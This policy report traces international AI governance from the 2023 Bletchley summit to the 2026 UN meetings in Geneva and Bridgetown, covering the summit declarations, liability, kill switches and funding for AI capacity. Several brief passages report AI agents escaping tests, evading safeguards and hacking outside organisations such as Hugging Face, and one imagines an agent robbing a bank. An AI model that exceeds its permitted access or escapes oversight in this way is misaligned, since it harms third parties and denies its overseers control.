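*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey in which 1,063 Americans, recruited online, compared 18 short messages about AI on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. A message's score rose when people picked it as most compelling and fell when they picked it as least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest, and was the worst or second-worst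 theme for most groups of respondents.

They attribute this to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth and responding poorly to dangers with no link to their own lives. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children to raise public demand for AI regulation in general, which they hope will also reduce the larger risks. Several of them work for campaigning organisations, and the test is better suited to planning a campaign than to building a theory of public concern. Some theme has to come last in any forced choice, and people who find a message compelling may not write to their representative. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, so three messages per theme may be too few.

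The test also leaves open whether concern about one danger reduces concern about another. It does suggest that campaigners would find it hard to make extinction the public's main worry about AI, at least in the United States. Regulation could still fall short of what they hope for, because a law that protects children from chatbots need not include any test for bioweapons.

### The climate taboo on adaptation

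Climate campaigners had the opposite fear. In the 1990s many of them avoided talking about adaptation because they thought people who expected to cope with warming would stop trying to prevent it. Al Gore, then a US senator, wrote in 1992 that believing we can adapt to almost anything is "a kind of laziness". In 2007 Roger Pielke Jr. and other researchers were still arguing in *Nature* for an end to what they called the taboo on adaptation.

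Experiments have given little support to the fear that attention to climate adaptation weakens support for cutting emissions. In the United States, Amanda Carrico and colleagues reported in 2015 that learning about adaptation had no such effect. A year later, Rachel Howell, Stuart Capstick and Lorraine Whitmarsh gave 800 people in Britain texts about either adaptation or mitigation and found no overall difference between the two groups' attitudes to mitigation.

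David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported in 2019 that support for a carbon tax did fall when people were also offered a painless measure, automatic enrolment in green electricity. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the measure would achieve. People seem able to worry about two dangers at once, but they may drop a demanding remedy if an easier one appears to solve the problem. The AI equivalent would be voluntary safety testing that makes binding rules look unnecessary, which could harm work on both present harms and long-term risks.

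### Attention and budgets

Trends in public attention also do little to support the distraction theory. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher in the months after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 than in the months before. After adjusting for general interest in AI, searches about copyright fell somewhat when searches about extinction rose, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, went up. Searches on most other topics showed no clear link to searches about extinction. These correlations are weak evidence, because one news story can affect searches on several topics at once.

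Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, so interest in extinction could have drawn little attention away from anything else. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspaper coverage of a present harm, suicides linked to chatbots, rather than a warning about the future, made the public curious about rules.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It pairs that result with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can keep documented harms out of view.

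Budgets can shift without any change in public opinion, because a few officials and foundation staff set them. In climate finance, adaptation gets the smaller share partly because projects such as sea walls earn no revenue to repay loans, which a survey of attitudes would not reveal. Similarly, a government that opens a testing institute for frontier AI models may hire the only engineers who could have audited its welfare software, even if every voter cares equally about both. To detect such effects, researchers would have to compare agencies and foundations that took up catastrophic risk with similar ones that did not, and track what each spent on present harms over several years.

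## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments also have to divide their attention when they negotiate. They held four international summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026, and the main subject moved from catastrophic risk to investment and development.

### Bletchley Park, 2023

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its purpose, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed a declaration, as did the EU (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, 2023).

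In *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, the Cape Town policy institute Research ICT Africa describes the signers of the Bletchley Declaration as dominated by the Global North. Under the climate convention, though, 14 of the 28 countries that signed count as developing, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but also Israel and South Korea.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* warned that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by design or by accident. Its signers were most concerned about cyberattacks and biotechnology, and they said the companies that build these models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for testing them. They gave much less space to bias, privacy and fairness. In one sentence, they welcomed policies that would help developing countries build up their AI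 capacity.

A smaller group met on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists those that agreed to work together on testing new models, including ten countries, the EU, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The group did not include China or any country from Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

Britain had already put £100 million into a government team on frontier AI, and now turned it into an AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute. Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation also announced an £80 million programme for AI projects in developing countries, starting in Africa, so the first summit produced some money for both causes.

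### Seoul, 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was smaller and added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to safety. Leaders of the ten countries from the testing group and the EU signed one declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed another, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Compared with Bletchley, the list of ministers in "The World and Japan" Database (2024) adds Mexico and New Zealand and omits Brazil, China and Ireland.

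Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the ministers promised to work out shared thresholds beyond which a frontier model would be too dangerous without safeguards. Examples included a model that helps people make biological weapons or one that evades human oversight. The ministers wanted to discuss proposals before the next summit, in France. By then, 16 companies were also to publish their own limits on severe risks, and they promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it within those limits.

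Governments have not agreed on a shared threshold. Such a threshold would have been the nearest AI equivalent to the 1.5°C aim in climate policy, and anyone could have used it to measure what governments and companies do.

### Paris, 2025

France held the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the summit statement on the Prime Minister of Canada's website. About 60 countries and organisations signed the statement, including China, India, Japan and the EU, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable*.

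The United States and Britain rejected the Paris summit agreement for nearly opposite reasons. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain complained the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back, and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

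The statement covered access to AI, jobs, market concentration and the environment. Ali Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, points out in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the statement contains nothing concrete about AI risks. It also leaves out the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

The opening address at the Paris summit invited delegates to dismiss existential risk as science fiction, but discussion of current harms was "also notably muted", according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Companies had promised in Seoul to have their safety frameworks ready for this summit, but groups that wanted to discuss them had to hire rooms in hotels around the city.

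Most of the announcements were about investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, and the EU announced a plan for €200 billion. Research ICT Africa also lists a coalition on AI's environmental costs, whose 91 partners included the governments of India, Kenya and Morocco, and $400 million for Current AI, a partnership to fund AI in the public interest. The French investment figure alone was more than 250 times that amount.

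### New Delhi, 2026

India held the fourth summit in February 2026. It was the first in the Global South, and some 300,000 people came. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The endorsers included the United States, China, Britain and the EU.

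The declaration's seven themes include access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). The declaration treats safety mainly as a way to get people to adopt AI, describing secure and trustworthy systems as "foundational to building trust". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, complained that delegates had talked urgently in the corridors about child safety, national security and loss of control, but that none of it "made it to the official outcome". Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, adds that the text avoids the fact that a handful of countries and companies control the computing power, data and expertise needed for frontier AI. The United States and China have about 90% of the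 world's AI computing infrastructure.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said in New Delhi that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI, yet his government endorsed the declaration. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, describes this as a possible sign that Washington is open to voluntary cooperation. A less hopeful explanation is that the endorsement placed no obligation on the United States. The declaration's measures, which include a charter on access to AI, a collection of tools for testing AI systems and a playbook for training workers, are all voluntary.

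Alongside the declaration, AI companies voluntarily agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, which could help governments see how AI affects jobs, and to test their models better in poorly served languages. The language commitment directly addresses a present harm, but the companies decide how to carry it out.

The Indian government expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. The largest pledges were for infrastructure over longer periods: $110 billion from Reliance over seven years and $100 billion from Adani by 2035. The United States offered export finance to countries that build their own systems on American chips, cloud services and models. Like export credits in climate finance, this money also helps the lender's own exporters.

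### Why the agenda changed

Wider membership is the most obvious explanation for the summits' move away from safety. They grew from 28 states at Bletchley Park (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026) to about three times as many at New Delhi. Brookings connects this change to a widespread wish to share in AI and a fear of being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that do not fit local needs.

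That explains much of what went into the New Delhi text, but not why catastrophic risk dropped out. Half the countries at Bletchley count as developing under the climate convention, and they signed the warning about catastrophe. The G7, which has no developing members, also turned away from the subject. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that the word "safety" does not appear in the G7 leaders' June 2025 statement on AI.

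Kraus thinks the Trump administration was the main cause. It saw foreign technology rules as a threat to American companies and was ready to answer them with tariffs, which gave other governments a reason to keep quiet about regulation. But he points out that France began planning its summit well before Trump's election.

Commercial competition fits the timing better. In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. By late 2023, around the time it signed the Bletchley Declaration, it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French company Mistral raised €105 million to build such models. One of Mistral's co-founders, a former digital minister, warned that the Act could "kill Mistral". Competition would also explain why both present harms and catastrophic risk received less attention at the Paris summit, since rules against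 either cost companies money.

These causes are hard to separate, because the American position was largely about competition with China and Europe. Still, it was mostly rich countries that moved safety off the agenda, and India then used the space to focus on development.

### The safety report and the network of institutes

The International AI Safety Report is one of two products of the early summits that survived the change. An international panel of experts under Yoshua Bengio writes it, and published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second shortly before the New Delhi summit. The report covers present harms such as scams, deepfakes and unreliable systems, catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and effects on jobs. It does not include advice on how governments should divide their money among these dangers.

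The 2026 edition examines practical measures such as tests for dangerous abilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises in advance to add a certain safeguard if a model shows a certain ability. Brookings considers the edition specific about these measures and open about how immature many of the tests are.

The International AI Safety Report resembles the work of the UN's climate science panel, but governments have made less use of it. They have not asked Yoshua Bengio's panel, which writes the report, for anything like the climate panel's study of 1.5°C of warming, and that would be hard to do before they agree on what level of risk they want to stay below.

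The other initiative to survive is the network of national AI safety institutes. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), the ten countries of the testing group and the EU declared that they intended to link these institutes. The United States launched the network that November with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

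Kenya, the only African member, was not in the group that signed in Seoul. In 2025 it took part in a Singapore-led exercise that tested models' safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili.

India is not among the network's members. It has announced its own safety institute, a central hub connecting start-ups, universities and government departments, according to *Designing India's AI Safety Institute (AISI)* by Chinmaya IAS, a company that coaches civil-service candidates. One of the institute's concerns is that AI systems are often inaccurate in Indian social settings. The network planned to meet at the New Delhi summit, but *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the same ten members in July 2026 as at the start.

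In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains. Britain and the United States had already renamed their own institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose job now includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

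The network now concentrates on how to test AI well. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, on topics such as choosing benchmarks, drawing out what a model can do, and making results comparable. Its next guidance will pay particular attention to AI agents. This work is useful for catastrophic risk, whatever the network is called. Britain's decision to stop working on bias, by contrast, affected present harms. A government can therefore use the language of security to keep its work on catastrophe while cutting work on discrimination, as critics of the 2023 extinction statement had feared.

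### Did safety lose ground or gain members?

Kraus and RUSI think governments pushed safety out of the summits and may now lack the institutions and trust they would need if a serious threat appeared. Others hoped that a wider group of countries would take up safety for their own reasons. Before the New Delhi summit, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argued in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that safety helps poorer countries develop. In 2022, criminals locked the computers of more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies and demanded a ransom. The attack cost about 2.4% of a year's national output. In Kenya, the mobile payment service M-PESA spread widely because people trusted its security and the institutions behind it.

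Wiaterek and her colleagues are right that insecure technology is expensive for a country with little money in reserve. But their examples do not involve AI, and testing frontier models for bioweapon skills would not have protected Costa Rica. The examples support strengthening local computer systems more than they support the Bletchley Park agenda. Wiaterek and her colleagues also put the cost of cybercrime in Africa in 2021 at $4.12 billion and wrongly call this 10% of the continent's output, when it was less than 1%.

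Research ICT Africa argues instead that global discussions of AI safety often concentrate on frontier risks and ignore harms common in Africa, such as targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. On that view, New Delhi had less to lose than Kraus suggests. But the summit disappointed Research ICT Africa too, because the declaration's commitments were thin and no new alliance of middle powers emerged. India instead joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on computer chips.

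The record better supports the view that safety lost ground than the hope that more countries took it up. Many more countries signed the New Delhi declaration than the Bletchley one, but the New Delhi declaration had little to do with either catastrophic risk or protection from present harms. The network that does the technical work has not grown.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

After the AI incidents of 2026, loss of control returned to the agenda. On 9 November Macron, who had hosted the investment-focused 2025 summit, brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

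The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed that day. Ten companies signed too, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Others could still sign. The list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but no longer includes the Japanese company Sakana AI.

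The wording was also still changing. Canada's copy lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that urgently need results, while the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

The United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. India, which had hosted the previous summit, and Kenya are missing from both lists. Twenty-eight countries had signed the warning about catastrophe at Bletchley, and 27 had signed the promise of thresholds in Seoul. The Dutch list for the Paris Call has only nine countries. Bahrain and Sierra Leone are the only developing countries among them, so the signatories hardly form a cross-bloc coalition.

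The signers want a common way of evaluating frontier models, with a focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also want safe channels for whistleblowers, and they want governments and companies to warn one another about serious incidents. The companies promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an internal test. The companies will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

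The Call sets no deadlines and contains no shared risk limits, more than two years after ministers in Seoul promised to develop them. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacks teeth. The Call does not address discrimination, lost jobs or poorly served languages, and offers developing countries little beyond easier access to evaluation methods and results. It promises them no money and does not mention the $3 billion fund for AI capacity that the UN Secretary-General has proposed.

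The Call goes further than the summit declarations in one respect, because the governments accept that laws should make clear who is responsible when AI does large-scale damage, including damage across borders. OpenAI and Hugging Face, which were on opposite sides of the July attack, both signed the Call. But it does not settle which courts would hear such a case or who would pay, and one of its stated reasons for clearer laws is to give AI companies "legal certainty".

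## The UN meetings on AI in Geneva and Bridgetown, 2026

Only a handful of governments wrote the Paris Call, though any government may sign it. By then the UN had two AI bodies of its own, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments had promised both in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 declaration on digital policy, and the General Assembly set them up by resolution in August 2025 (United Nations, 2026; ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025).

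### A panel and a dialogue

The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and review the evidence on AI's benefits and dangers. They report every year but may not tell governments which policies to adopt. The Dialogue is a yearly two-day meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, its mandate is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to help AI serve the UN's development goals.

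The climate convention requires every state to report its emissions and rich states to help pay for climate measures elsewhere. The two AI bodies, by contrast, rest on a resolution, which is only a recommendation. It does not require any state to report, limit or pay for anything, and neither body has money for projects. A COP also adopts decisions, whereas the Dialogue ends with a summary that its two co-chairs write. Governments cannot block the summary and are not bound by it.

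AI diplomacy is roughly where climate diplomacy was in 1990. The UN's climate science panel published its first report that year, and in December the General Assembly opened the negotiations that led to the climate convention. AI now has a scientific panel and a forum for discussion, but nobody has a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The United States objected even to the panel. When the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 states, including China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

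### Geneva, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, later said that 111 of these countries, about two-thirds, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That is nearly four times the number of countries at Bletchley Park.

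*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, points out that the Dialogue's breadth gives it legitimacy but also makes agreement on substance harder. The 18-page summary by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, supports this. They observed four areas of emerging agreement, and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes two of them. One is that AI holds great promise, provided that governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access. The other is that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.

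A health ministry that subscribes to a chatbot has access to AI, and it also has capacity if its own staff can check whether the chatbot gives safe advice in the local language and refuse to buy it if it doesn't. Developing countries got the distinction between access and capacity into the summary, but they didn't get a figure for how much capacity anyone would fund. South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the meeting that commitments need to be "backed by financing & measurable progress".

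Child protection stood out among the recurring themes, which also included human rights in general. Agreeing on what those rights require of companies is harder. According to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), 180 practitioners and advocates met in Geneva on 8 July to discuss how to bring rights-based benchmarks into the UN process. They also launched work on building human rights checks into the design of AI products, but this work does not bind any company.

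Catastrophic risk made less progress than either. The scientific panel presented its first report in Geneva and warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing abilities, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. Safety was one of the meeting's four themes. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, led that discussion. In their Fortune article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they argue that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. Ministers had promised such thresholds in Seoul two years earlier, so Geneva made little progress on them.

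Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also complain that the scientists and the diplomats work on separate tracks, with no formal way for the panel's evidence to reach the negotiators. They want a trust fund to help people from poorer countries take part, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel.

The meeting's timing explains some of this caution. The Dialogue closed a few days before the attack on Hugging Face reached its height, so governments in Geneva were still discussing loss of control as a future risk. The two largest AI powers were also drifting apart, to judge by Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

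### A climate principle for AI

Two networks of southern civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, wanted much more from Geneva. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) sets out their five demands:

- an end to "AI extractivism", by which they mean building AI on poorer countries' cheap labour, minerals, land and water
- common but differentiated responsibilities in international cooperation on AI
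- an end to corporate impunity
- fairer rules on data
- public investment in computing power

None of the five is about catastrophic risk.

The second demand applies the founding principle of the climate convention to AI. Climate negotiators can base responsibility on emissions, measured in tons. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably computing capacity, most of which, as the two networks point out, belongs to American and Chinese companies. Duties in proportion to capacity would therefore fall mainly on two countries, one of which voted against the scientific panel. The principle may be fair, but it cannot get those countries to take part.

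### The Finnish and Norwegian call

The incidents of the summer had changed the discussion by September. At the General Assembly that month, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 21 September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal with other leaders. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

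The signers refer to AI systems that have evaded test safeguards and broken into real systems. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and to make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

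The last request goes beyond anything in the Paris Call. An institution with powers of verification would be closer to a nuclear inspectorate than to the network of safety institutes. But the signers ask other governments only to explore the idea, and they do not say what should happen to a company that fails a test.

Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission were the first to sign. Seven of the 20 count as developing countries under the climate convention: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. That makes the group a better example of a cross-bloc coalition than the signers of the Paris Call. The United States, China, India, Brazil and Barbados were not among the first signers. By 20 November, 32 states had signed.

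### Bridgetown, 23 November

Barbados and the UN held their Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, the day after the climate talks in Antalya closed without an overall agreement. The UN had expected about 150 participants, some of them online. More than 250 representatives of governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to Tan's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. The organisers removed two obvious reasons for the meeting to fail by planning no negotiated text and leaving military AI off the programme.

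Guterres proposed a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework at the summit. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its parts: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can use the rest. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, had said beforehand that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems. A Barbadian hospital buying a diagnostic tool, for example, could ask the supplier for results from a test that other countries also recognise, instead of inventing its own.

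Guterres urged governments to finish the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That is ambitious but possible for a voluntary document, since the climate convention itself took about fifteen months to negotiate. But the General Assembly has not ordered a negotiation, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether the deadline still applies. The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is the obvious place for the work, and its co-chairs already have the task of seeking common understandings.

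The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres has proposed a $3 billion fund for the same purpose.

In an unusually concrete proposal, participants suggested that countries share regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Pooling makes sense for small states because they would need the chips only occasionally. Suppose ten countries each need 64 GPUs for a tenth of the year, to test models or train small ones. If each country buys its own, together they own 640 chips that sit idle nine-tenths of the time. A shared pool of 128 chips could do the same work with half its capacity left free. Pooling would work less well in an emergency that hit the whole region at once, because every member would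 want the chips in the same week.

A pool like this would help mainly with present harms. It is far too small to train a frontier model, but a university could use it to check how a medical chatbot performs in a Caribbean creole. In a brief on capacity-building published the day before the summit, the scientific panel pointed out that AI models still perform worse, and can be less safe, in African and Caribbean languages.

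Capacity also matters when an attack comes from abroad. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most of them have no such team.

### If an agent robs a bank in Barbados

During a public conversation at the summit, someone asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. They also asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She answered yes to both, and added that the buyer's ability to end access must be "a condition of the sale".

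The first question was plausible. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all revealed that their models accidentally hacked other organisations during tests, according to *AI accountability* in the International Bar Association's *IBA Global Insight*.

A claim would be difficult under present law. Suppose a company's agent escapes from a test in California and destroys $10 million of a Barbadian bank's money. The bank could sue at home, where the loss occurred, but the company's assets are in the United States, so an American court would have to enforce the judgment. The bank would also have to prove whose agent it was. Even OpenAI, with full access to its own records, was slow to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bank would probably have to show that the company had been careless, too.

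Governments could remove the last obstacle by making developers pay regardless of fault. They accepted a similar rule for satellites in a 1972 treaty, which makes a state that launches an object into space liable for any damage it does on the ground, however careful the launch. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid 3 million. Such a rule for AI would suit the case Mottley was asked about, in which the company itself is running the agent. It would fit less well if a criminal misused a model, or if someone downloaded a model and ran it without the developer's knowledge.

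A claim like the bank's is still far simpler than most claims for climate damage. It involves one company, one victim and a loss that an accountant can calculate, whereas Nepal would have to trace a flood to the emissions of many countries over many decades.

The kill switch deals with a different danger. It would let Barbados stop its own banks and ministries from using a model that had started to misbehave. It would not stop an agent attacking from outside, because the victim of such an attack need not be using the model. Using the switch would also leave a bank that relies on the model to detect fraud without that protection during the emergency.

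For now Barbados depends on AI less than this suggests. *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds* (Joseph, 2026) reports that the country's financial regulators had found no measurable evidence that AI posed a systemic risk, though they wanted closer monitoring. Mottley was asking for protection before the country needed it, which is easier than asking afterwards.

In July American lawmakers also proposed that their government should be able to order dangerous AI tools to be switched off quickly, according to Nation News' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wanted a switch in place before regulation, according to the headline of Popowicz (2026), *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*. Unlike the United States, Barbados cannot give orders to the companies that build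 the models and can only refuse to use them.

### From debt clauses to AI contracts

Mottley's two answers resemble two things she had already tried in climate diplomacy, with very different success.

At COP27 in 2022 she argued that oil and gas companies should put at least ten cents of every dollar of profit into a fund for loss and damage. Making an AI developer pay follows the same principle, that the company that profits should cover the harm it does abroad. Governments created the fund that year, but no company has to contribute to it.

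Her other idea was to write protection into contracts. When Barbados restructured its debts in 2018 and 2019, it got creditors to accept a clause that lets it postpone payments for two years after a major natural disaster. She then made such clauses part of the Bridgetown Initiative, her plan for reforming international finance, and in 2023 the World Bank began to offer a similar pause to small states. A kill switch as a condition of sale applies the same reasoning to AI, since a small state that cannot impose a treaty may still be able to negotiate the terms of its own contracts.

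That record suggests that the switch is the more realistic of the two demands. It costs a developer little, since Barbados has only about 280,000 people, and it does not require the company to admit fault. But the disaster clause is triggered by a measurable event, while a government and a supplier could argue for weeks over whether an AI system is behaving dangerously. Creditors also had to deal with Barbados because it already owed them money, whereas an AI company that dislikes the terms can choose not to sell there. The demand would therefore carry more weight if the Caribbean countries made it together.

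### Who was there, and what binds them

Ministers from Finland and Norway were due in Bridgetown, and the Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, said afterwards that the summit had heeded her country's call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* (2026). Mottley reported that participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. In return, the Nordic governments endorsed wider access to expertise and evaluation. This began the kind of exchange that small island states and rich countries made in Paris in 2015, when one side backed prevention and the other backed help.

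So far the island states and the Nordic countries have exchanged only words. The island states gave up nothing by offering their support, and the Nordic countries offered no money for the GPU pools. Barbados also lacks the leverage that India and China had in the ozone talks, because companies will build frontier AI whether or not Barbados takes part.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, had little representation. The UN expected a senior diplomat from the United States and a group of experts from China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster in the Global South, where Microsoft hopes to sell it. Macron, also by video, said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed the Paris Call.

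Macron also made the strongest suggestion, that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can sell in a market. The EU market is too large for most AI companies to give up, so a condition there could change how they behave everywhere, and Barbados would benefit without having to negotiate. But the Call does not require anyone to pay for damage, so the bank in Bridgetown would still have to sue.

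Nothing that governments agreed in Geneva or Bridgetown is binding. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, proposes that Britain use its presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes the United States and China but not Barbados, to secure global guardrails against loss of control over AI. It warns that Britain will need American and Chinese support.

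## Who pays for AI safety and AI capacity

The participants in Bridgetown asked for shared pools of chips without settling who would buy them. Since 2024, UN officials and advisers have been working on the wider question of who should pay for AI capacity in poorer countries.

### From an advisory body to a $3 billion target

The idea of a global fund comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, whose expert members served in a personal capacity. The fund was meant to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country would have enough skills, data and computing power to adapt existing models to its own needs. The body found that no existing fund had the scale and mandate to pay for this.

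Governments were more cautious. In the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted the same month, they asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, for "innovative voluntary financing options" instead of creating a fund. This ruled out compulsory contributions before anyone had designed a financing scheme.

UN Secretary-General Guterres's July 2025 report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, sorts countries into five tiers. Those in the lowest have weak internet connections, unstable power, few experts and usually no national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy, against 59% of all UN members. Countries in the top tier train large models and easily attract private investment. In the two lowest tiers the expected returns are too small to attract investors, so Guterres proposes that grants go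 there first.

He proposed starting with $1–3 billion to move a group of countries from the lowest tier to the next over two to four years. A country in that next tier has some computing power in its universities or ministries, a small pool of specialists and a few trial projects in fields such as health and farming. The UN classes 92 countries as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. Split equally among them, $3 billion would give each about $33 million and $1 billion about $11 million, neither of which would buy much in a country that first needs a reliable power supply.

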